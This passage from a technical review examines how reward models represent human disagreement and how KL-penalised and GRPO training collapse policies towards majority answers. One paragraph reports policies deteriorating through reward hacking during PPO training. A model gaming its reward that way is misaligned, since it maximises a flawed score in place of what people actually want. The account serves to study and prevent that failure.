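If 12 people prefer one response and 13 the other, this measure gives 0.48. If all 25 call the pair a tie, it gives 0.5, the highest possible value. So unanimous indifference counts as slightly more disagreement than an almost even split, which is the same confusion as in the log-odds argument. The raw data distinguish the two cases, so somebody could use them to compare the gaps that reward models give to pairs most people called equal with the gaps they give to pairs that divided people. Jiang and colleagues measured rater spread well, but for the reward models they tested correlation, not the size of gaps.

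### An accuracy ceiling on subjective questions

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where users vote on two chatbots' answers. They kept creative and everyday prompts that don't call for technical accuracy. Users named a winner in 78.8% of the comparisons, but two independent annotators who looked at 50 of them found both answers acceptable in more than 92%.

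Reward models that are better at identifying correct answers evidently aren't much better at predicting these votes on matters of taste. Seven models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2 scored between 60.0% and 68.7% at predicting the votes, and one of them matched another that had beaten it by 12.8 points on RewardBench 2.

Jia and colleagues infer that people typically split about 70 to 30 on subjective questions, because a model that always sided with such a majority would be right 70% of the time. But accuracy would have the same limit if people were unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. We can't tell which is true unless several people judge the same pair. Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps. A reward model that puts the winner ahead by 0.04 has the same accuracy as one that puts it ahead by 5, though only the first would fit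 a population that is nearly evenly split. The study therefore gives indirect evidence that people disagree, but no evidence about whether the rewards reflect that disagreement.

### Disagreement among reward models

The information may instead lie in model uncertainty, with retrained reward models disagreeing most where people do. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) compared ten reward models on the four categories of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Scores ran from 1 to 20, and the table gives variances across the models.

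| Category | Score of the accepted response, mean variance | Gap between the two responses, mean variance | Gap, median variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The variance of single scores is nearly the same across categories, and much of that variance probably comes from the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Gaps between scores don't depend on that constant, and their variance is about 26 times as large for chat as for reasoning. Since chat is more open-ended than mathematics or code, this might suggest that model uncertainty reflects open-endedness.

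The way the ten models were built suggests a duller explanation. They share a single frozen language model and differ only in a final linear layer. Model k gives a response the score w_k · z, where z is the shared network's numerical representation of the prompt and response. For responses A and B, the variance of the gap is then

(z_A − z_B)ᵀ Σ (z_A − z_B),

with Σ the covariance of the weights across the ten models. The further apart the two responses lie in the shared representation, the larger this tends to be. Two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in a single step would produce a tiny variance however hard the problem was. The chat category draws partly on deliberately easy comparisons, in which the good and bad responses presumably look very different. That would also explain why chat-hard, which is no less conversational, has only a third of chat's variance.

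Fully retrained models might behave differently. Eisenstein and colleagues found large disagreements between reward models from different pretraining runs, which ten layers on one frozen network can't show. In any case, RewardBench provides one accepted and one rejected response per prompt, with no record of how people's preferences were split. Banerjee and colleagues measured model uncertainty by category and didn't set out to relate it to disagreement among raters.

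### Averages for whole prompts

That leaves the prompt-level score, which varies far more from prompt to prompt than human ratings do in the HelpSteer2 results from *Poolwise* described earlier. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a smaller contrast on the original HelpSteer, where differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in human ratings and 45% to 65% of the variation in scores from each of the eighteen models they tested. For two commercial language models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 60% and 55%. These judges rated on a fixed scale, so the free constant in pairwise training can't fully explain the contrast with human ratings.

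These averages contain useful information, because subtracting them made the selected responses less helpful in the opening section's experiment. The subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the chosen responses and shifted the selection towards prompts whose available responses were worst. For the two Claude judges, the losses in the same test were 0.10 and 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

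Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models that differed only in whether the loss included each prompt's average rating. With the average included, the larger of the two sizes they tried selected responses that were 0.118 points better, though it was slightly less accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

Other parts of the variation look like error. Nearly all the public reward models gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings barely changed with prompt length. Among fourteen reward models, those with a larger share of their score variation between prompts tended to do worse on RewardBench 2's Ties test, with a correlation of −0.61, but the uncertainty interval runs from −0.96 to −0.02.

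All of this concerns quality rather than contestedness. The selection experiment on HelpSteer couldn't have tested for contestedness, because that dataset has only one annotator per response and so can't show disagreement between raters. HelpSteer2 has three to five, so a researcher could check whether prompts that divide its annotators get unusual average scores. A model trained on ratings might well give those prompts middling scores, but it would do the same for prompts whose answers everyone finds dull.

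## Reward models that predict a distribution of judgements

In the worked example about eating meat, an ordinary reward model gives the same score to the firm yes, whose ratings have a spread of 4, and to the survey, which every rater gave a 3. The model outputs a single number, which can represent the mean rating or the spread but not both.

Combining the mean and spread of the ratings into one score doesn't reliably distinguish divisive answers from mediocre ones. Suppose a developer subtracts half the standard deviation of the ratings from their mean. The firm yes, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, then scores 3 − ½ · 2 = 2, the same as an answer that everyone rates 2. Any other smooth formula would also give some divisive answers the same score as some that raters agree are mediocre. A distributional reward model predicts a distribution of judgements for each response. Several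 research groups have built one, but it is often hard to tell whether the predicted spread reflects disagreement among people or the model's own uncertainty.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed and whether they were paying attention.

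Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose a mention of the grant is worth 10 to the 20% of customers who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so a Bradley-Terry model gives mentioning it a lower reward than omitting it.

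Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ P(a over b),

where the sum runs over all the alternatives b in the set A. The Borda count is also an average of percentiles. For each person, find the share of alternatives that the response beats, then average these shares over everyone. A student who badly needs the grant therefore counts no more than one who slightly prefers to hear about it, if both place it equally high on their lists.

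When hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the Borda count and the average utility put responses in the same order. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others. A synthetic experiment in the paper has responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. For a response at 0.8 or above, half the people value it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average value is still its number. The response at 0.9 beats 90% of the alternatives for its supporters. For its opponents, it ties with the other divisive responses at the bottom, which counts as beating 10%. These average to a Borda count of 0.5, the same as a response that everyone values at 0.4. The trained Bradley-Terry model followed the Borda count closely, so it gave divisive responses middling scores.

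Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the average utilities, however much data it has. This limit applies to the distributional models they propose.

### A mean and a variance

Their first model predicts two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the response's utility as a draw from the bell curve they define. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

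P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Training raises the probability of the choices people made. A second version, the categorical model, replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed set of evenly spaced utilities. Both versions gave high variances to the divisive responses in the synthetic experiment.

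To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²).

The r² is the share of all variation in utility that comes from differences between responses rather than differences between judgements of the same response. In the worked example, the capital question would have an r² of 1 and the question about meat an r² of 0.

They tested the measure on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the mixture has no information about which criterion applied to each comparison. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

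Both models therefore detected the conflict without labels for it. An r² value means little by itself, because the two models' values differ by 0.26 on the same helpfulness data. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, and the experiment didn't check whether σ is larger for responses that divide people who follow the same instructions.

The researchers also tested whether the variance was useful on pairs of one safe response and one harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, and the categorical model initially did so 32.1% of the time. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, the categorical model's rate fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. For the mean-and-variance model,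 the same change lowered the rate from 30.5% to 20.3% but reduced accuracy by two points. Penalising spread works here because harmful answers score high on one criterion and low on the other, but it would also penalise a firm answer about meat.

### Learning from ties and strong preferences

The formula above assumes that each response's utility is an independent draw, although the same person judges both responses. In the opening section, four raters scored one response 5, 4, 3 and 2, and scored another 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every rater preferred the first, but the formula predicts that only 74% would, even with the true means and variances. A model trained on such comparisons would have to shrink σ to fit them, so its σ doesn't measure how much raters' scores vary when raters differ only in strictness.

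Zhang and colleagues changed the model to let the two utilities be correlated during training, which replaces the denominator with √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B). They set the correlation ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. That share is a rough substitute for the correlation, since the four raters above called no ties and their pair would get a ρ of zero.

Their second, more important change is to make the model predict what share of annotators will call a pair a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. It counts a difference in utility below 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. If two responses have the same mean utility and the difference between their utilities has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts 90% ties. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% strong preferences on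 each side. The model can therefore distinguish indifference from polarisation, whereas a Bradley-Terry model cannot.

For HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each response separately, Zhang and colleagues also trained a five-class model, which predicts the share of annotators who will give each rating from 1 to 5. They measure how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. A response predicted to get half 1s and half 5s scores 0.25, and one predicted to get only 3s scores 0.

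The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices and its score for detecting strong disagreement. The detection score is the probability that the model rates a random pair with strong preferences on both sides as more divisive than a random pair that annotators agreed on, so 0.5 is chance. For Bradley-Terry models, a smaller reward gap counts as more divisive.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
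|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 training | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-class | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model detects some disagreement and loses no accuracy. The five-class model detects the most on HelpSteer2 but is slightly less accurate than Bradley-Terry. These successes are modest, since a score of 0.648 means the model picks out the divisive pair about 65 times in 100. Only 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly divided, so a detection score from a test of 500 pairs has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05. It is therefore uncertain whether the new training detects disagreement better than the old (0.615 against 0.549).

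Because four annotators sometimes agree by luck on a contested pair, even a perfect model would score below 1.

Zhang and colleagues used the five-class model to find the 50 divisive WildBench prompts described in the previous section. They had it score answers from five leading language models and took the prompts with the highest average scores. Of these, 21 were splits over refusals and 8 were underspecified requests. The number of refusal splits is encouraging because they are rare in HelpSteer2, on which the model was trained. But refusals may simply look like answers that some annotators would rate 1, and the researchers neither asked people to rate the answers nor read a random sample of prompts for comparison.

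### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The original formula predicts that 76% of people prefer A. If we multiply both means and both standard deviations by 10, the prediction is still 76%, because the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons cannot determine this scale or a constant added to every mean.

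They state the result for one multiplier applied to everything. But people compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt, like the constant C(x) in an ordinary reward model. A model could predict large standard deviations for a question about the capital of New Zealand and tiny ones for a question about eating meat, and still fit every comparison equally well. In practice a single network scores all prompts, which probably limits how much the multiplier varies, but training on the comparisons doesn't correct the variation that remains. This makes it harder to use σ to tell which prompts are contested.

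A further problem is that when the means are equal (μ_A = μ_B), the formula gives Φ(0) = ½ whatever the standard deviations are. The three good stories and the three answers about meat therefore still look alike unless the data also include comparisons with a worse response.

Zhang and colleagues' version largely avoids the scale problem, though they don't present it that way. They fix the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5, so multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 would turn most predicted ties into strong preferences.

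### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with labels for single responses. Each label records whether a response clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of clearing the two bars, and z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals them, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

The two probabilities thus determine the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 98% of people say a response clears the low bar and 2% say it clears the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.24. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2. The first response is like the survey of views on meat, and the second is like the firm yes.

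The argument is correct if the labels come from the people whose disagreement σ is supposed to measure. In simulations, Fang and colleagues drew each label at random from a response's true distribution, and the model recovered both the means and the standard deviations. In their experiments on real data, however, the labels came from one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, or from one of two DeepSeek language models used as judges. The researchers set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of that source's scores. Each response has only one score from a given source, so its labels contain no disagreement. With enough data, these labels alone would push σ towards zero for every response, except where the model being trained couldn't predict the source's score from the text. The anchors therefore tie σ partly to that model's uncertainty about another model's score.

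The researchers also counted each tie as half a vote for each side and then discarded pairs with an exactly even split. This removes the most evenly divided pairs and those that everyone called a tie.

The table shows some of their results for 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref. In most RewardBench pairs, one response is clearly better. PPE Preference contains about 16,000 human preferences from outside the training data.

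| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Two anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Two anchors from DeepSeek Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% |
| Skywork alone | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash alone | 81.7% | 57.6% |

Anchors raised accuracy considerably on RewardBench but barely on PPE Preference. The Skywork row suggests that much of the gain comes from copying a better reward model's judgements through the anchors. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra labels would have tested this, but the comparison didn't include one. DeepSeek Flash's labels helped even though DeepSeek Flash was a slightly worse judge than the model trained on them, so copying may not explain all of the gain.

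The mean-and-variance model without anchors did no worse than Bradley-Terry here. In Zhang and colleagues' table, a model with the same basic formula predicted MultiPref choices barely better than chance. That result may be due as much to training details as to the design.

Fang and colleagues then used 3-billion-parameter versions of the reward models, also trained on MultiPref, to improve a small policy, and measured the results with a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b. When the reward models chose the best of up to 64 responses, the anchored models chose better responses than the others did. Scoring by a low percentile of the predicted distribution improved the choices further. In training with PPO, a standard algorithm for optimising a policy against a reward, the anchored models gave stable gains, while the policies trained on majority labels or on the unanchored mean-and-variance model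 soon deteriorated through reward hacking. These tests show that the anchored models resist reward hacking better, but they don't show that σ measures disagreement, because UltraRM-13b gives only one number per response. Penalising σ would also help with reward hacking if σ instead marked the responses that the reward model scores least reliably.

### More than one peak

A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits polarised ratings badly. The firm yes about meat got ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the best-fitting curve peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave.

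*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from image generation to get around this. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small second network starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by those numbers, until a reward remains. Different starting noise can lead to different rewards, so the researchers draw 32 samples for each response. If half the samples fall near the bottom of the scale and half near the top, the model has predicted two peaks. The five-class model can also represent two peaks, or any other shape on a five-point scale.

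Wang and colleagues compared the samples with people's individual HelpSteer2 ratings, which range from 0 to 4. One measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, it was 0.80 for the diffusion model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. The diffusion model also did better on two other measures of distance. For correctness, it had a smaller Wasserstein distance than the baseline (0.85 against 1.02) but did slightly worse on the other two measures.

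With so few raters, even a perfect prediction can score badly, so a distance of 0.8 on a five-point scale isn't necessarily poor. If a population splits evenly between 0 and 4, the ratings of four people drawn from it will differ from the true distribution by 0.75 on average. A more serious weakness is that none of the baselines was a five-class or mean-and-variance model, so the test doesn't show that the diffusion design predicts people's ratings better than a simpler distributional model would.

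Several peaks become more common as disagreement grows. The samples for helpfulness formed several peaks for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those whose ratings were at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The pattern for correctness was nearly identical. But 37.6% is high for responses on which people agreed. Since 43% of the responses had ratings at least two points apart, these figures imply that 45% of all responses got several peaks, and that only about 53% of those had ratings at least two points apart. Several peaks are therefore weak evidence that people disagree about a particular response.

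The training method may explain the false alarms. Each response in the training corpus has only one value per rated attribute, such as helpfulness or coherence, so the data contain no disagreements between people about the same response. The model can learn a spread only from responses that have similar representations in the frozen language model but different values. Some of those differences come from raters' tastes, and others from real differences in quality that the representations don't capture.

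The samples also don't follow the distribution that the model learned, because Wang and colleagues exaggerate the text's effect on each denoising step sevenfold. They chose that setting because it ranked responses best on RewardBench 2, scoring 65.6, compared with 57.6 without the exaggeration.

Results on questions with checkable answers also suggest that the spread partly reflects the reward model's ignorance. On mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of decisions for which the samples for the best two candidates overlapped most. Accuracy on the rest was 57.0%, up from 50.8%. Informed people don't disagree about which of these answers are correct, so the overlap indicated where the reward model was likely to be wrong. That is useful, but a developer would be mistaken to read the overlap as controversy. When they trained a policy with the diffusion model, they first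 averaged the samples into one number, so the policy never received the spread.

### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward functions, each of which gives a response a single score. A set of reward functions is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the weighted share of functions that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, then reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score coffee higher. The calibration error ε is the average squared difference between the two shares.

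The members of a calibrated set should keep giving different scores as long as people disagree, however much data there is, unlike the retrained copies in an ensemble that measures model uncertainty.

The main guarantee is that a small set of reward functions is enough. If we draw k people at random and give each a reward function that matches their preferences, the share who prefer coffee has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some set of k functions must have an error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, ε is at most 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. The proof establishes that such a set exists but gives no way to find it, since nobody has access to people's full preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt when every vote share is known.

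A second theorem limits how much of the weight can fall on outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with people far more often than the best possible function does. The limit is loose when the data is very divided. In MultiPref, the minority's share averages 37%, so even the best single function disagrees with people at least that often. No function can disagree more than 2.7 times as often, since that would exceed 100%. If the threshold for counting as an outlier is below 2.7 times, the theorem still allows more than half the weight to fall on outliers.

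Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time. The first learns from the observed vote shares, and each later one learns from the errors left by the earlier ones. For each of four datasets, they trained eight reward models, each built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error possible for any single reward function that always sides with one response, and adding more than about six brought little further improvement.

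That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. On a 70 to 30 split, a single function that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.09. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 0.85 has an error of almost zero if we convert the gap to a probability. Halpern and colleagues count only which response each function prefers because they want to train a separate policy on each function. But their test doesn't show that the set of functions predicts votes better than one Bradley-Terry model trained on the same vote shares.

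A set of reward functions can have perfect pairwise calibration and still not show which answers people like most. Suppose half the population ranks the answers about meat as yes, survey, no, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. The survey is nobody's first choice in the first population and a third of people's first choice in the second, yet the same set of reward functions could be perfectly calibrated to both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data aren't enough to determine the true mixture of preferences or people's first choices. The definition of pairwise calibration also doesn't allow ties, so if people pick at random between two good stories, half of the reward functions must prefer one story and half the other.

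### How many ratings, and whose

When each response has only one rating, the only way to separate disagreement among raters from differences between responses is to assume that similar texts deserve similar ratings. With two ratings, half the squared difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the variance among raters. This estimate is extremely noisy for one response, but a model can average over thousands of responses. Two or three ratings for each of many responses can therefore be enough to train a model to predict rater spread.

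Checking the predictions for individual responses takes more ratings per response. If ratings follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from four of them has a relative error of about 82%. Halpern and colleagues show that having few judgements also inflates their calibration error. With four votes on an evenly split pair, even a perfectly calibrated set has an expected squared error of 0.0625. This makes it hard to tell how close the best set is to the truth, though it doesn't change which set is best. Their datasets average between 3.5 and 10 judgements per pair, and the 10 in the largest dataset come from reward models instead of people. The 25 judgements per item that Jiang and colleagues collected for Infinity-Chat would make a better test, but none of these four later projects used them.

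There is also little evidence on how well these models predict the judgements of new raters. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on the dataset it came from. Fang and colleagues' results on PPE Preference come closer to such a test, because those votes are from other people. They report the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. When trained on HelpSteer2, the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model scored 0.248 and the anchored models scored between 0.229 and 0.234. The anchored models' probabilities were therefore slightly more accurate for new people than a constant 50%, while the Bradley-Terry model's were barely more accurate. The test doesn't measure whether responses with a large σ divided the new raters.

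Changing the raters can change both the mean and the variance of the ratings. Suppose high-income students rate an answer about the Pell Grant 2 and low-income students rate it 5. If 80% of the raters have high incomes, the mean is 2.6 and the variance is 1.44. At a school where half the students have high incomes, the mean would be 3.5 and the variance 2.25. Nobody can calculate the school's mean and variance from the raters' without knowing which group gave which rating, and none of these designs uses that information in training.

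## What a policy takes from its reward in theory

Ordinary policy training uses one number per response, however much a distributional reward model predicts about people's judgements. How much of a reward's spread reaches the trained policy depends on the training objective, and can be determined exactly for the KL-penalised objective.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

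E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to one. This gives a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels and leaves

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

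Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, so if a perfectly trained policy lacks variety, it is because the target does.

Z also cancels when we compare two responses:

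ln( π*(A)/π*(B) ) = ln( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) + (r_A − r_B)/β.

The prompt-level score has no effect on this ratio, because a constant added to every reward cancels in the gap.

Rater spread has no effect either. Suppose that, instead of using an average, a developer scored each response with the rating of one randomly chosen person. The objective contains only the expected reward, so the best policy would be the same as with the mean rating. In the worked example about meat, the firm yes, the firm no and the survey all have a mean of 3. The best policy gives them in the reference model's proportions, exactly as it does with three stories that everybody likes. (Disagreement about which of two responses is better does get through, because it makes the Bradley-Terry gap between them smaller.)

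The same reasoning applies to model uncertainty. If three retrained reward models score a response 1, 3 and 5, and the developer trains on their average, training rewards it the same as a response that all three score 3. A developer can subtract a penalty for uncertainty before training, but training still uses only one number per response.

Response spread is the only one of the four that affects the policy. The reward gap between two responses is divided by β and added to the reference model's log-odds between them.

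### Seventy people to thirty

Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer a response recommending coffee to one recommending tea, and the reward model has learned the correct gap of 0.85. The table shows how often the best policy recommends coffee if these are the only two responses.

| β | Reference model recommends coffee 50% of the time | 10% of the time | 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
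| 0.5 | 84% | 38% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% |

Only the top left figure matches the vote. With an even reference model, the policy's odds of coffee are the odds among people raised to the power 1/β, so β = 0.1 turns 7 to 3 into about 4,800 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999% for the majority's answer at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, even a slight preference becomes a near-certainty. If 52 people in 100 prefer one of two synonyms, the best policy uses it 99.97% of the time.

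These values of β are meaningful only if the rewards are true log-odds. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a reward model with score gaps that are too large will concentrate the policy further on high-scoring responses.

Raising β to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the reference model more influence. If the reference model recommends coffee 10% of the time, the best policy does so only 21% of the time, although most people prefer coffee. A β of about 0.28 would give 70% here, but a prompt on which the reference model leaned differently would need a different value. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias, since it remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which the policy practically ignores the minority, "preference collapse."

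*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to claim the opposite. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model does. The proof is correct, but that probability can still be tiny. With an evenly split reference model and β = 0.01, the policy would recommend tea about once in 10³⁷ answers.

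### Equal rewards and the reference model's habits

When two responses have equal rewards, the second term of the ratio is zero and the policy keeps the reference model's proportions, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model, asked for a prime number below 20, gives "7" sixty times as often as "13". Both answers are right and have the same reward, so the best policy also gives "7" sixty times as often. Lowering β gets rid of wrong answers such as "9" without making "13" more common relative to "7".

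Giving equally good answers equal rewards doesn't reduce variety among them, but it can't create variety that the reference model lacks.

Evenly spread rewards have a worse effect. Suppose eight stories have rewards spaced evenly from 1 to 0, as Song and colleagues wanted for open-ended prompts, and the reference model produces each story equally often. At β = 0.1, each story is about four times as likely as the next one down, so the policy produces the top story 76% of the time. At β = 0.01, it almost always produces the top story, so a reward designed to show that a prompt is open-ended trains the policy to respond as if the prompt had one right answer.

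GX-Chen and colleagues combine both effects to argue that the objective is "designed to mode collapse". With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely. When rewards are equal, a response that was rare before training remains rare. Two good responses with different rewards can be equally likely only if the reference model favours the one with the lower reward, and then only at one value of β. With three or more good responses, generally no value of β makes them all equally likely.

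Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, helps less than people often assume. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the formula for the best policy, but responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference model.

Their remedy changes the reward. They choose a threshold τ for what counts as good and pick one good response z as an anchor, for instance the one that the reference model gives most often. Every response y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

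r(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ).

The extra term cancels the differences in the reference model's probabilities for good responses, so all good responses become equally likely. In the primes example, with "7" as the anchor and β = 0.1, "13" gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 60, or about 0.41.

Giving the same bonus to every response that reaches a threshold τ works well when the question asks for a prime number, because nobody has a reason to prefer one correct answer. But it doesn't reproduce the split in people's preferences. If coffee and tea both reach τ, the policy recommends each half the time, whether people split 70 to 30 or 95 to 5. If only coffee reaches τ, tea gets no bonus, and with a small β the policy almost never recommends it. Much therefore depends on where the developer sets τ, and how much better one good response is than another no longer matters.

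### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO commonly subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For two responses with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the results are +1 and −1. Rewards of 5 and −5 also give +1 and −1.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this leads. In groups of two, only the sign of the reward difference counts. In very large groups, the policy maximises the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of its own responses' rewards. They also show that GRPO's usual penalty acts like the reversed KL divergence, so a policy that has stopped changing satisfies

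π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − (A(y) − Ā)/β ),

where A(y) is the expected normalised reward of y and Ā is its average over the policy's responses.

For GRPO with two possible answers and groups of two, A is 1 − p for the better answer and −p for the other, where p is the policy's probability of giving the better one. Vojnovic and Yun cite 0.04 as the default β in a common training library. With that value and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, p is 98%. This holds for a 51 to 49 split as well as for 99 to 1, because the calculation doesn't include the size of the gap. Under the ordinary KL-penalised objective with the same β and reference model, a 51 to 49 split would give 73%. Even if the reference model hardly ever gave the better answer, GRPO would raise p to at least 96%.

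If two stories are equally good, the gap between their scores is only the reward model's error, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that error as large as a real difference in quality would be. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true utility plus noise. The division helps when the noise is small compared with real differences in utility, and does harm when scores are noisy and close together. A reward model's errors are largely fixed, as the hedging experiment showed, so the enlarged errors keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

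Some information does survive the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analyse rewards that are either 1 or 0. If k of G responses are right, the policy moves from the wrong responses towards the right ones with a strength of

√( k(G − k) ) / G,

which is the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, an even split gives 0.5 and a single right answer gives 0.33. Without the division the strength is the square of this number, 0.25 and 0.11. So for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO still learns more from divided groups, though the contrast is weaker.

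Fractional rewards, which a developer would use to record how many people approve of an answer, fare worse. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommending items, considers rewards equal to the share of 40 people who named an item. If one list in a group contains an item that one person named and the other lists contain no named items, that list gets the same normalised reward as it would if all 40 people had named the item. The paper calls this a worst case rather than a typical outcome, but the reward was meant to distinguish an item named by one person from an item named by all 40.

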